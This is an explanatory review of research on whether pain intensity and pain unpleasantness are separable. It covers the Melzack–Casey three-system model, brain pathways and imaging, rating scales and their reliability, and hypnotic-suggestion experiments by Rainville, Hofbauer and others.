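# Separating pain intensity from pain unpleasantness in human brain studies

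## The two dimensions of pain and the brain regions linked to them

Pain varies in how strong it feels, called its intensity, and in how much it bothers the person who has it, called its unpleasantness. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Someone who recognises a burning behind the breastbone as heartburn may find it only a nuisance, while someone who takes a pain of about the same strength in the same place for a heart attack finds it much more unpleasant. Researchers therefore ask people to rate intensity and unpleasantness separately. Since the 1960s, they have also tried to find out whether different parts of the brain produce the two.

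Pain intensity and pain unpleasantness are both distinct from nociception, the nervous system's detection and signalling of stimuli that damage tissue or come close to it. Nociception can occur with little or no pain. The American anaesthetist Henry Beecher described soldiers who felt little pain from grave wounds when the wounds meant leaving the front. The same men reacted normally to the prick of an injection, as Hofbauer (2002) recounts in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Pain Perception and Its Alteration by Conscious State*. Pain can also occur when no nociceptive signal could have reached the brain. Melzack and Katz (2012), in *Pain*, describe paraplegic patients with severe pain in parts of the body below a complete cut through the spinal cord.

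The International Association for the Study of Pain, the field's main professional body, includes both dimensions in its current definition of pain. *The introduction and current status of the multidimensional model of pain neurobiology* (Casey, 2023) quotes the definition, which describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either goes with actual or potential tissue damage or resembles an experience that does. A person can therefore be in pain without an injury. But the experience has to be unpleasant, so a sensation that a person does not mind at all does not count as pain, however strong it is. This makes the definition awkward to apply to patients with pain asymbolia, who after brain damage report feeling pain but do not seem to mind it.

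### Melzack and Casey's model

In the first half of the twentieth century, physicians made little use of the distinction between pain intensity and unpleasantness. Medical schools taught that pain was a sense like vision, with its own nerve endings, spinal pathway and centre in the cortex or the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays almost all signals bound for the cortex. They described fear and misery as a "reaction to pain" that came afterwards.

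In 1965 the psychologist Ronald Melzack and the physiologist Patrick Wall revised this picture with their gate control theory. They proposed that cells in the dorsal horn, the part of the spinal cord where sensory fibres from the body arrive, pass on more of the incoming signal when thin fibres are active and less when thick fibres are. Messages from the brain also adjust how much the cells pass on. The theory explained how the same injury could hurt more or less on different occasions, but it did not do much to explain why pain is unpleasant. Melzack tried to fill this gap with Kenneth Casey, a neurophysiologist who had just spent time in a laboratory devoted to emotion and the brain. Casey recalled in 2023 that Melzack had seen the gap and that Wall, from what he had heard, was much less concerned about it. Melzack and Casey's chapter came out in 1968 in the proceedings of a symposium on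 the skin senses. When Casey reread the symposium's experimental papers on pain, he found that they did not address its unpleasantness.

The chapter replaced the idea of a single pain centre with a model of three interacting systems. Casey's *Toward a Neurophysiology of Pain* (1969) describes the neural connections in detail.

The sensory-discriminative system carries information about where a stimulus is, when it comes and what it is like. Casey assigned it the fast routes up the spinal cord, which are thick fibres at the back and an evolutionarily younger bundle at the front and side. Both end in the lateral thalamus, which passes the signal to the somatosensory cortex. Recordings in animals supported this assignment by showing that neurons along these routes respond to small patches of skin, are arranged in an orderly map of the body and follow rapid changes.

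The affective-motivational system (Melzack and Casey wrote "motivational-affective") makes pain unpleasant and drives the wish to escape it. Its slower, evolutionarily older fibres run to the reticular formation (a diffuse network in the core of the brainstem), the grey matter at the centre of the midbrain and the medial thalamus. Signals then reach the limbic system, which includes the hippocampus, amygdala and cingulate cortex. Neurons on this route carry little information about location, and many also respond to other senses. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain region made animals behave as if in pain, and damage to it made them respond less to harmful stimuli. Surgeons had relieved intractable pain by destroying tissue in the medial thalamus. Casey also pointed to patients with frontal lobotomies or asymbolia who could feel that a pinprick was sharp, locate it and judge which of two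 stimuli was stronger, but lacked the usual aversion.

The third system, which Casey called central control and later texts call the cognitive-evaluative dimension, covers attention, expectation and past experience. Its pathways run down from the cortex and limbic system and alter signals in the other two systems. Casey's best evidence came from Pavlov's dogs. When food always followed a painful stimulus to one leg, the dogs stopped showing signs of pain at that leg, but the same stimulus to another leg still upset them. The brain must have identified the leg in time to change the response. Casey inferred that the fast pathway delivers the location early enough for central control to act on the slower signals.

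This evidence established that behaviour towards harmful stimuli depends on structures outside the supposed pain pathway. It was weaker evidence for a distinction between intensity and unpleasantness. A dog or cat that stops struggling may feel weaker pain or may mind the pain less, and its behaviour does not show which. Only the patients could describe what they felt, but they had brain damage and had not rated intensity and unpleasantness separately on scales.

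Casey also argued against the older idea that unpleasantness is merely a reaction. If it were, he reasoned, people and animals that show no aversion must either be hiding it for some mysterious reason or be having pain that is not painful, which he considered absurd. But the second option is absurd only to those who already count unpleasantness as part of what makes something pain. A defender of the older view could reply that the sensation is fully present and only the reaction is missing. Data on pathways cannot determine which description is right, though data can show whether one component remains when the other is lost.

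The model also placed intensity in a different system than later researchers did. In the 1968 diagram, which Melzack and Katz reprint, the sensory-discriminative box is labelled "spatio-temporal analysis", and the words "central intensity monitor" are in the affective-motivational box. Casey explained why in 1969. Structures in the affective-motivational system also respond moderately to harmless touch, so he proposed that strong aversion depends on how intense their activity becomes. But he also held that patients without aversion can still rank stimuli by strength. Both systems must then carry information about strength, and the model gives no reason to expect separate sets of regions for intensity and unpleasantness.

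### From the skin to the cortex

Later anatomical work filled in the pathway, which Hofbauer traces from the nociceptors, nerve fibres that respond to damaging or nearly damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. A-delta fibres have a thin insulating sheath, conduct fairly fast and produce the initial prick of a burn or a cut. C fibres have no sheath, conduct slowly and produce the dull, aching pain that follows. People feel only the sharp pain when experimenters block the C fibres, and only the burning, dull pain when they block the A-delta fibres. Casey says that both kinds of fibre have preferential access to the affective side of pain, and that nobody knows how they get it. On this account, the quick pain can't simply be matched with sensation and the slow pain with suffering.

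In the dorsal horn, the fibres signal to two types of neuron. Nociceptive-specific neurons respond only to harmful stimuli. Wide-dynamic-range neurons respond to gentle touch, firm pressure, pinch and painful stimuli, and fire faster as the stimulus gets stronger. The axons of many of these cells cross to the other side of the cord and form the spinothalamic tract, which runs up the front and side of the cord to the thalamus. Neighbouring tracts run to the reticular formation and the midbrain.

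The spinothalamic tract divides at the thalamus, and the idea of two pain systems is based on this division. Neurons in the lateral nuclei have small receptive fields (the area of skin from which a stimulus can make the cell fire), and their firing closely tracks the strength of a stimulus. Monkeys can detect a change of as little as 0.2°C in painful heat, but they do this less well when experimenters inject a local anaesthetic into one of the lateral nuclei. These nuclei project to the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), a strip behind the central groove of the brain that also processes touch. Neurons in the medial nuclei have large receptive fields that cover both sides of the body, respond irregularly and change their firing with the animal's behavioural state. They project to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Researchers therefore usually interpret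 the lateral system as carrying the sensory-discriminative dimension of pain and the medial system as carrying the affective-motivational one.

The evidence for the lateral half is more direct, because blocking it impairs discrimination. Hofbauer also cites two monkeys that became worse at detecting and discriminating painful heat after they lost S1 on both sides. In the thalamus, the case for the medial half is inferred from how its cells respond. Their responses are vague and vary with behavioural state, so the cells would be poor at measuring a stimulus and may instead be involved in how the animal feels about it. They might equally be involved in attention or alertness.

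Several regions fit this scheme poorly. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, receives input from S1, the ACC and its own thalamic nucleus, and sends output to the amygdala. Damage to the insula can cause asymbolia, which suggests an affective-motivational role. But its blood flow also tracks the strength of a cool stimulus on the skin, which is a sensory function, and it helps regulate heart rate and blood pressure. The secondary somatosensory cortex, S2, lies on the upper bank of the groove above the insula. Its name and location suggest that it belongs to the lateral system, but in monkeys researchers have found few nociceptive neurons in S2 proper and more in the area next to it. Painful stimuli also increase activity in the prefrontal cortex, motor areas and cerebellum, which have no obvious place in a two-part division.

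Casey, the model's co-author, stopped defending it in its original form. In *The Determinants of Pain Revisited*, Casey and Lorenz (2000) acknowledged that the 1968 chapter had presented conceptual problems for pain research. In 2023 Casey described pain as a fusion of discriminative and affective mechanisms, which are physically distinct but become active together so completely in pain that the person cannot normally tell them apart. He wrote that it is not known what determines the degree of joint activity. He also conceded that the original model had not properly separated the unpleasantness of the sensation itself from unpleasantness that comes from what a person thinks about it. When a person believes their chest pain is a heart attack, for example, some of the extra unpleasantness may be fear of dying, and a single rating can include both this fear and the unpleasantness of the sensation.

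Melzack later proposed the neuromatrix, a widespread network of loops between the thalamus, cortex and limbic system whose combined output produces the sensory, affective and cognitive dimensions of pain together. *Pain in the Brain* (2025), a review chapter, contrasts the early theories with modern approaches that also treat pain as distributed processing. Parts of the network may still be specialised, but an experiment has to demonstrate this because the connections alone do not show it.

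### What brain scans measure

Most of the human experiments use one of two methods, both of which measure neural activity indirectly, through the extra blood that active neurons draw in. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a short-lived radioactive tracer, often labelled water, and the scanner maps where it collects. This gives regional cerebral blood flow (rCBF), averaged over about a minute. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) needs no injection. It uses the different magnetic properties of blood with and without oxygen, and its signal peaks about four to six seconds after a stimulus begins. To find the activity that goes with pain, researchers scan people in two conditions, such as painful heat and harmless warmth, and subtract one map from the other. The result shows where blood flow differed reliably between the conditions. Pain is not the only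 possible cause of these differences, because painful heat is also hotter, more alarming and harder to ignore than warmth, and it gives people a reason to pull the arm away. A region that shows no difference may still be active in both conditions. For this reason, the later scans used hypnosis, which let researchers hold the heat constant and change only what people felt.

Talbot, Marrett and colleagues (1991), in *Multiple representations of pain in human cerebral cortex*, applied the method to pain when it was still new. Painful heat raised activity in S1, S2 and the ACC on the side of the brain opposite the stimulus, whereas vibration on the skin in similar experiments had activated mainly S1. The S1 result was hard to reproduce. About a decade later, Hofbauer found it in only about half of the imaging studies and suspected that differences in method were the reason. The ACC result was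 easier to reproduce, and its interpretation mattered more. Talbot and colleagues described the region as one "thought to regulate emotions", which made it easy to treat the ACC as the region responsible for pain's unpleasantness.

### What "anterior cingulate" refers to

That step depends on which part of the cingulate cortex the scans showed. The cingulate gyrus is a band that curves over the corpus callosum, the bridge of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Older papers split it into front and back halves and called the whole front half the ACC. Anatomists now distinguish four regions by their cell layers and connections. The ACC, in this narrower definition, wraps around the front end of the corpus callosum. It helps control internal organs and is active when people feel sad or happy. The midcingulate cortex lies behind it, above the corpus callosum. It takes part in choosing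 responses and contains two motor areas with fibres running down to the spinal cord. The other two regions are the posterior cingulate and the retrosplenial cortex.

Pain studies activate the midcingulate cortex more consistently than any other part of the cingulate cortex. The pain-related activity that papers from the 1990s reported in the "ACC" was therefore often in what is now called the midcingulate cortex, and findings about emotion from areas further forward do not automatically apply there. The midcingulate cortex may still play a role in unpleasantness, since its front part has connections with the amygdala and researchers associate it with fear and avoidance. But more unpleasant pain also gives people more reason to act, so midcingulate activity that rises with unpleasantness could reflect either the feeling or preparation to respond to it.

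## How intensity and unpleasantness are rated, and how far the ratings differ

Researchers can set the temperature of a metal plate on someone's skin, but they depend on the person's report to measure the pain. The claim that pain has two dimensions, intensity and unpleasantness, therefore depends on whether people can use two rating scales to report two different things.

### The scales and their instructions

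The visual analogue scale is a line with a phrase at each end. The person marks a point on the line, and the researcher measures how far along the mark is. Researchers use separate lines for intensity and unpleasantness. In *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, an imaging study, participants rated intensity from "no pain" to "extremely strong pain" and unpleasantness from "no pain" to "extremely unpleasant pain".

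The labels at the ends of a rating line limit what people can report. If the lower end of an unpleasantness line stands for the absence of pain, someone who felt a strong pain but did not mind it at all would have no correct place to mark. Labelling the lower end "neutral" or "not unpleasant" avoids the problem.

People rarely separate intensity from unpleasantness in everyday speech, so researchers explain the difference before asking for ratings. The usual explanation, from the pain researcher Donald Price, compares pain to the sound of a radio. A version of it appears in the case study *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. As the volume goes up, a listener can say how loud the sound is and, separately, how unpleasant it is to hear. Pain intensity is like loudness. Unpleasantness depends partly on intensity but also on other things, just as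 a listener may hate one song and enjoy another at the same volume. Price and his colleague Stephen Harkins also told participants that a pain might be equally intense and unpleasant, but asked them to judge the two aspects "independently". *Demand Characteristics Underlying Differential Ratings of Sensory Versus Affective Components of Pain* (Fernandez and Turk, 1994) quotes these instructions as an example of how researchers may lead people to give two different answers.

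In magnitude estimation, people give the first stimulus a number instead of marking a line, then choose later numbers in proportion, so a pain that feels twice as strong gets a number twice as large. On a line, a mark at 60 may not mean twice as much pain as a mark at 30. *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures* (1983) tested this by having chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers rate six temperatures from 43 to 51°C on the intensity and unpleasantness lines. The marks predicted how people judged the ratio of pain between two temperatures, such as 47 and 49°C, which supported treating the lines as ratio scales.

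Both sets of ratings in that study followed a power function:

rating = k × Sⁿ

Here S is the strength of the stimulus, k is a constant and n determines how steeply the rating climbs. n was 2.1 for intensity and 3.8 for unpleasantness, so doubling S would multiply the intensity rating by about 4 and the unpleasantness rating by about 14. People clearly used the two lines differently. But according to these equations, unpleasantness is proportional to intensity raised to the power of 1.8 (3.8 divided by 2.1), so the average unpleasantness rating can be calculated from the average intensity rating. The different exponents therefore do not show that one rating can change while the other stays the same.

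Verbal descriptor scales use words that researchers have ranked in advance, with separate lists for intensity and unpleasantness. One example is the Gracely Box Scale, which participants used in *Pain sensitivity in posttraumatic stress disorder and other anxiety disorders*. It has 21 numbered boxes for each dimension, and its top descriptors are "extremely intense" for intensity and "very intolerable" for unpleasantness.

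Whether ratings of intensity and unpleasantness differ can depend on the type of scale. In 1989 Duncan, Bushnell and Lavigne had eight people rate painful heat with both visual analogue scales and verbal descriptors. With the descriptors, people rated the heat as relatively more intense than unpleasant, but the researchers could not detect this difference with the visual analogue scales. They concluded that verbal descriptors may be more sensitive. However, researchers also decide how many points each word is worth, and scoring the unpleasantness words differently could make the difference larger or smaller.

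In the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which Melzack published in 1975, patients choose words from 20 groups. Ten groups describe sensory qualities, such as throbbing or burning, and five describe feelings, such as exhaustion and fear. The sensory score therefore reflects what a pain is like as well as how strong it is, and the affective score includes more than unpleasantness. Some researchers use the affective score to measure a patient's general distress. A treatment that changes only one of these scores has not necessarily separated unpleasantness from intensity.

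### Differences between types of pain

In *Sensory-affective relationships among different types of clinical and experimental pain*, Price, Harkins and Baker (1987) used the same pair of visual analogue scales for several kinds of pain. Patients rated their pain at its maximum, usual and minimum levels. Women in labour rated theirs in four phases, from early labour to pushing. Patients with cancer pain or chronic pain rated unpleasantness higher than intensity, while women in labour and people with experimentally induced pain rated intensity higher.

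Neither difference would mean much alone, because the two lines have no common unit, and a mark at 60 for unpleasantness is not necessarily "more" than a mark at 50 for intensity. But a mismatch of units should produce a gap in the same direction in every group, and here the direction reversed between groups. Price and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a threat to health or life makes pain more unpleasant without making it stronger. The groups also differed in other ways, such as how long the pain had lasted. And a cancer patient may have included fear of the disease in the unpleasantness rating, the ambiguity that Casey later acknowledged in the 1968 model.

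The labour data also include a comparison among women in labour, rather than between different kinds of patient. When the women focused on the birth of the child, they gave considerably lower unpleasantness ratings than when they focused on the pain. Their intensity ratings did not show this drop.

Intensity can also rise without a clear rise in unpleasantness. In *The meaning of pain* (1998), 32 cancer patients whose pain got worse with movement rated it before and after physical therapy. Their intensity ratings rose, but their unpleasantness ratings did not rise significantly. Perhaps they minded the extra pain less because they knew the exercise had caused it. But a modest increase could go undetected in a group of 32. Patients who believed their pain came from the cancer gave higher ratings on both scales, which does not fit the idea that threat affects only unpleasantness.

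The relation between the two ratings also varies among laboratory pains, as Pierre Rainville and colleagues found in 1992 when they compared heat, cold, electrical and ischaemic pain (the ache that builds up in a limb without blood flow). In some recent experiments, people rated unpleasantness much higher than intensity, the reverse of what Price and colleagues reported for experimental pain. In *Assessment of light sensitivity using the Ocular Photosensitivity Analyzer*, 29 healthy volunteers looked at increasingly bright light. When the light became painful, their median ratings were 59 for unpleasantness and 19 for pain intensity.

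These numbers exaggerate the gap between the two dimensions of pain, because glare can be unpleasant without hurting. When the light was only uncomfortable, the volunteers already gave a median of 25 for unpleasantness and 5 for pain. Their later ratings probably combined the unpleasantness of the pain with that of the glare. The same problem affects ratings of the thermal grill, a set of alternating warm and cool bars that can feel painful even though neither temperature is painful alone. In *Perception of Thermal Pain and the Thermal Grill Illusion*, participants rated the grill at 7.4 mm for pain and 15.3 mm for unpleasantness. They may have found the odd sensation unpleasant but barely counted it as pain.

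*Eyelid heat pain sensitivity in healthy participants* found a smaller effect, using heat at every site. At the temperature where heat first became painful, people rated it as more intense on the forearm (26.9) than on the eyelid (24.0), but their unpleasantness ratings did not differ reliably (32.5 and 33.9). The difference in intensity was less than 3 points, and finding a reliable difference on only one of the two scales is weak evidence of separation. The researchers would need to show that the difference in intensity was reliably larger than the difference in unpleasantness.

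### How much of the gap could be measurement error

Within one type of pain, ratings of intensity and unpleasantness usually rise and fall together. *Pain and the emotional brain* (Stankewitz, Mayr and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.86 for cold pain, which means the two ratings shared 74% of their variance (0.86 squared). The other 26% could reflect a real difference between intensity and unpleasantness, but some of it must be error. Even two ratings of the same feeling would not correlate perfectly, because people hesitate, misremember and mark the line carelessly.

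Statisticians correct for this with a measure's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences and not from random error. The formula is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of intensity × reliability of unpleasantness)

If we assume that both ratings have a fairly high reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.86 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.96, and the shared variance rises from 74% to 91%. That leaves only 9% of the variance for anything specific to one dimension.

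The same assumption affects any study that analyses the gap between the two ratings. If both ratings vary by about the same amount, the reliability of the gap is:

(reliability of each rating − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

With a reliability of 0.90, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.29. So less than a third of the variation in the gap would be real. The results depend heavily on the assumed reliability:

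| Assumed reliability of each rating | Corrected correlation | Shared variance after correction | Share of variation in the gap that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 82% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 91% | 29% |
| 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

Frequent differences between the two ratings do not show that people feel intensity and unpleasantness differently, because random error can also make the ratings differ. Stankewitz and colleagues found that the ratings differed in 75% of trials, on a scale with steps of 5 points. The standard deviations were 14 points for intensity and 17 for unpleasantness. If these are the standard deviations of single ratings and the reliability is 0.90, random error alone would make two ratings of the same feeling differ in about 73% of trials.

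Measured reliabilities are often below 0.90. They are usually intraclass correlations, which show how well people's ratings agree when researchers repeat the test. *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* found a value of 0.72 for heat pain across two days, and *Test–retest reliability of laser evoked pain perception and fMRI BOLD responses* found 0.66 for laser pain across two sessions. In *Effects of Contact‐Heat Stimulation Intensity on the Reliability of Subjective Pain Rating*, most values for people with high heat tolerance were between 0.55 and 0.82. All of these values are for ratings of pain, not unpleasantness.

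Putting 0.72 into the formula gives a corrected correlation of 1.19, which is impossible. Part of the reason is that a person may really feel more pain on one day than on another. This lowers the reliability across days, but it doesn't make two ratings differ when the person gives them seconds apart for the same stimulus. The formula also requires the errors in the two ratings to be independent. They probably aren't, because someone who overrates a pain's intensity may start from that number when rating its unpleasantness. Such shared errors raise the observed correlation, so the true one could be lower than 0.86.

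To find out whether the gap between a person's intensity and unpleasantness ratings is more than random error, researchers would have to present the same stimuli several times in one session and vary which rating comes first. They could then estimate how reliable each scale is under the conditions in which people use it. They could also check whether the gap is consistent, since random error would not produce a consistent gap. For example, a person who rates cold as more unpleasant than intense on odd-numbered trials should also do so on even-numbered trials.

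Random error tends to cancel out over many ratings, so it is also less likely to explain average differences between conditions. The reversal between cancer and labour pain is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference than the 26% of unshared variance. A high correlation in one experiment does not show that the two dimensions are the same. If researchers played one unpleasant noise at ten volumes, ratings of loudness and unpleasantness would rise together almost perfectly, and would separate only when the researchers changed the sound. Heat-pain experiments often change only the temperature. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* combined the two dimensions into a single rating of "painfulness", partly because they are highly correlated in heat pain. This is reasonable when intensity and unpleasantness move together, but a single rating cannot show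 whether they separate.

### Whether the scales create the distinction

If the instructions lead people to give two different ratings, adding participants will not remove the gap, because bias does not cancel out as random error does. The systematic review *The sensory and affective components of pain* reports that researchers have long treated intensity and unpleasantness as separable but seldom present evidence for it. Ephrem Fernandez and Dennis Turk examined the problem in a 1992 review and tested it in their 1994 paper.

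One concern is demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead participants to give the results the researcher expects. One study told people to think of sensation and distress "as two separate things". Someone who has just rated sensation as 6 can remember that number and choose a different one for distress to fit that instruction.

Fernandez and Turk induced ischaemic pain in 20 male students. An inflated cuff cut off the blood supply to one arm, the student squeezed a grip device 20 times, and an ache then built up over several minutes. The student reported each time the pain reached a new level on a scale that ended at 9 (intolerable). Everyone attended two sessions a week apart. Ten students rated both sensory pain and distress in each session. The other ten rated only one of the two in each session and did not know what they would rate the following week.

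In the first session, students who gave both ratings together reached a rating of 9 for sensory pain after an average of 12.5 minutes and 9 for distress after 14.9 minutes. They reached the lower levels of distress later than the matching levels of sensory pain too. For students who gave the ratings a week apart, the curves for sensory pain and distress were almost identical, with no significant difference at any level. Fernandez and Turk concluded that asking for both ratings together exaggerates the difference between them.

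Another possible explanation for the result is that someone who rates only distress has nothing to contrast it with, and so may report how bad the pain is overall. A week later, the same person may do the same when asked only about sensory pain. If so, people can tell the dimensions apart, but only when asked about both together. Fernandez and Turk may have added to the confusion by defining sensory pain as "the physical intensity of the noxious stimulation", which describes what the cuff does to the arm more than what the student feels.

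Demand characteristics also do not easily explain the direction of the gap. Price and Harkins's instructions asked for independent judgements but did not say which rating should be higher, yet cancer patients and women in labour gave opposite patterns. Participants could still have guessed that cancer pain ought to be especially distressing, so demand characteristics are a less likely explanation but remain possible.

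In Fernandez and Turk's second experiment, ten more students rated the two components a week apart, so they could not have produced a gap by remembering one rating while giving the other. Before each session, they took a capsule of brewer's yeast that the researchers described as a potent painkiller. This time the ratings differed. Students who rated sensory pain first took 16.2 minutes to reach a rating of 9 for sensory pain and 22.5 minutes to reach 9 for distress. Those who rated distress first took 18.6 minutes for sensory pain and 24.1 for distress.

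Fernandez and Turk attributed the gap to a selective effect of the placebo on distress, but the placebo may have reduced sensory intensity too, though by less. Students in the first experiment who rated both components together reached the top of the sensory scale after about 12.5 minutes, compared with 16 to 19 minutes for students who took the placebo capsule in the second. This comparison is uncertain because it is between separate experiments, and the second had no group without the capsule. Still, a larger drop in unpleasantness does not establish that only unpleasantness changed.

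## How hypnotic suggestion changes one rating more than the other

Fernandez and Turk described their placebo as a painkiller, which does not single out either dimension of pain. Hypnotic suggestion can be more specific. The hypnotist first asks the person to relax and concentrate, which is called the induction, and then tells them that an experience will change in a stated way. Researchers can suggest that a pain will feel weaker, or that it will bother the person less, without changing the stimulus. In the 1990s, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used such suggestions to try to change one rating at a time.

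### The procedure

People differ widely in how they respond to hypnosis, so researchers usually test volunteers beforehand, often with the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, Form A. After a standard induction, the person hears twelve suggestions, for example that a hand is sinking or that they will forget something, and scores one point for each they carry out.

Hofbauer, who took part in Rainville's work and used the same procedures in a later experiment, began with 22 volunteers and kept 10 who could reliably change how strong a pain felt. Their suggestibility scores ranged from 1 to 10, with a mean of 6.9, so at least one of them was hardly suggestible by the usual measure. Because Hofbauer chose people for the ability he was studying, the size of his effects does not apply to people in general. The selection matters less for showing that intensity and unpleasantness can separate,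 since a few people who can separate them would be enough.

The hypnotic induction takes about 15 minutes. In *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation* (Desmarteaux, Streff and colleagues, 2021), participants listened to a recorded version. They stared at a cross, heard that their bodies were becoming heavy and relaxed, and then heard a count from 1 to 20 meant to deepen the hypnosis.

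To change unpleasantness, Rainville asked people to reinterpret the sensations, whereas the suggestions for intensity were that the heat itself would feel stronger or weaker. De Pascalis, Varriale and Cacace (2015) print the wording of their suggestions in *Pain Modulation in Waking and Hypnosis in Women*. To make electric shocks to a finger more unpleasant, they told women that "you will continue to experience normal sensation" but that the experience would seem worse, as if a vice were tightening on the finger. They also described the experience as "more painful", so this suggestion was not only about unpleasantness. To weaken the shocks, they asked the women to imagine a plastic glove that dulled all feeling in the hand. Desmarteaux and colleagues asked people to imagine that their foot had turned into metal, which conducts electricity, or into rubber, which does not.

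In Hofbauer's experiment, people then put their left hand up to the wrist in circulating water for 60 seconds, either slightly warm (35°C) or painfully hot (46.0 to 47.5°C). Hofbauer set the hot temperature separately for each person so that, without any suggestion, they rated its intensity between 40 and 80 out of 100, which left room for the rating to rise or fall. He gave the suggestion before the immersion and stayed silent during it. Afterwards people rated intensity and unpleasantness separately. The intensity scale started at "no burning, pricking, stinging sensation" and the unpleasantness scale at "not at all unpleasant". Ratings could go above 100.

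Because hypnosis might have lingering effects, all participants started in the ordinary waking state, then underwent hypnosis without pain suggestions, and then hypnosis with them. Half heard the suggestions for stronger pain first, and half heard those for weaker pain first.

### Three experiments with hot water

Rainville (1999), in *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation*, reports three experiments on healthy volunteers with training in hypnosis. All three used a one-minute immersion of the hand in water at 45.0 to 47.5°C. They differed in what the hypnotist suggested:

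| Experiment | Suggestion | Intensity ratings | Unpleasantness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less unpleasant | Little change | Changed as suggested |
| 2 | More or less unpleasant | Little change | Changed as suggested |
| 3 | More or less intense | Changed as suggested | Changed too |

People could therefore find the heat more or less unpleasant while rating it about equally strong, but when they rated it as weaker or stronger, their unpleasantness ratings changed in the same direction. Hofbauer's ten volunteers showed the same pattern as Experiment 3. His suggestions were only about intensity, but both ratings changed significantly, and they correlated at 0.81.

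These participants gave both ratings after each immersion, a procedure Fernandez and Turk had found to exaggerate the difference between the two. But a habit of giving two different numbers would affect the ratings in much the same way whether the suggestion was for more or less unpleasantness, so it would not by itself make the unpleasantness rating rise and fall with the suggestions while the intensity rating did not change.

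People who were more suggestible showed larger changes in the rating that the suggestion was about, which was unpleasantness in Experiment 2 and intensity in Experiment 3. Rainville concluded that the wording of the suggestion determines which dimension changes, and that hypnosis itself favours neither.

Researchers disagree about how much the induction does without any suggestion about pain. In Hofbauer's experiment it changed neither rating. But Desmarteaux, Giguère and colleagues (2026), in *Dispositional factors affecting the analgesic response to imagery and mindfulness suggestions*, found a large drop. They gave 34 people electric shocks to the ankle before hypnosis, after an induction alone, and after inductions with two kinds of suggestion for pain relief. The induction alone lowered pain ratings by about 21 points out of 100 from the level before hypnosis, and adding suggestions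 that used imagery lowered them by only about 3 more.

The shocks before hypnosis always came first, however, so people may have got used to them. Hofbauer's waking condition also always came first, but his participants showed no such drop, perhaps because a minute in hot water causes a different kind of pain from a brief shock. Either way, comparing different suggestions under hypnosis, as in Rainville's Experiments 2 and 3, is more reliable because the induction is the same in both conditions.

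### A model in which intensity feeds unpleasantness

Rainville explained the asymmetry with a successive-stage model, which Wade, Price and colleagues had proposed in 1996 to describe patients' pain. In this model, how unpleasant a pain is depends mostly on how strong it feels, but also on what it means to the person and on the situation. Intensity affects unpleasantness but not the reverse, so a change in the pain's meaning alters unpleasantness without changing intensity.

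An invented formula shows how this works:

U = 0.8 × I + C

U is unpleasantness, I is intensity and C stands for meaning and context. C is positive when the meaning makes the pain worse and negative when it makes the pain easier to bear. Suppose that I is 60 and C is 10. Then U is 48 + 10, or 58. The table shows what happens when a suggestion changes C or I:

| Situation | I | C | U |
|---|---|---|---|
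| No suggestion | 60 | 10 | 58 |
| The pain matters less (C falls by 25) | 60 | −15 | 33 |
| The pain feels weaker (I falls by 25) | 35 | 10 | 38 |
| The pain feels weaker but is just as unpleasant | 35 | 30 | 58 |

Lowering C takes 25 points off unpleasantness and nothing off intensity. Lowering I takes 25 points off intensity and 20 off unpleasantness, although the meaning of the pain has not changed. Real ratings may not be linear, and in the 1983 study of visual analogue scales, unpleasantness rose faster than intensity as the heat increased. But the asymmetry holds under any formula in which intensity affects unpleasantness and unpleasantness does not affect intensity.

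The last row of the table describes a result that Rainville did not obtain. Intensity falls by 25, but unpleasantness stays at 58 because C rises by 20. This is possible under the model, and it would be needed for a double dissociation in the ratings, in which one manipulation changes only unpleasantness and another changes only intensity. Rainville's suggestions produced only the first of these changes. Hofbauer uses the term "double dissociation" for brain activity, where suggestions about unpleasantness changed activity in the cingulate cortex and suggestions about intensity changed activity in S1.

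The model also differs from Melzack and Casey's, in which signals reach the affective-motivational system by a separate route. Rainville's ratings do not rule out such a route. Unpleasantness changed when the hypnotist made suggestions about intensity, but those suggestions may also have acted on unpleasantness directly, because anyone who imagines a protective glove is imagining safety as well as numbness.

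The wording of the suggestions could also produce some of the asymmetry. When De Pascalis and colleagues suggested that the shocks would feel more unpleasant, they told the women that the sensation would stay normal, which amounts to an instruction not to change the intensity rating. When they suggested that the shocks would feel weaker, they did not say that the shocks would stay just as unpleasant. To test the effect of wording, researchers could suggest that a pain will grow weaker but bother the person as much as before. This would be a harder test of the successive-stage model than any of the three experiments, and a fall in unpleasantness ratings would support the model.

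### How suggestion acts on pain

In *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation*, Rainville (1998) compared PET scans of hypnotized people exposed to painful heat, with and without suggestions about its unpleasantness. The suggestions increased blood flow across much of the frontal cortex on both sides, and more so on the left. Suggestions for more unpleasantness and for less both contributed to the increase, so it cannot be a direct measure of how unpleasant the pain was. It may come from understanding the words, holding them in memory or reinterpreting the heat, though Rainville called such interpretations speculative. Hypnotic induction without suggestions strongly increased blood flow in the visual areas at the back of the brain instead, perhaps because people were relaxed and picturing things.

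In 2021, Desmarteaux and colleagues separated hearing a suggestion from acting on it, which those scans could not do. They used functional MRI to scan 24 people listening to the suggestions about metal and rubber, and again during the shocks that followed. The average intensity rating was 46 after neutral instructions, 56 after the suggestion for more pain and 40 after the suggestion for less. While people listened, activity fell in the anterior midcingulate cortex and the parietal operculum (the region that contains S2), and rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in memory and context. Again, the researchers detected no difference in these changes between the suggestion for more pain and the suggestion for less.

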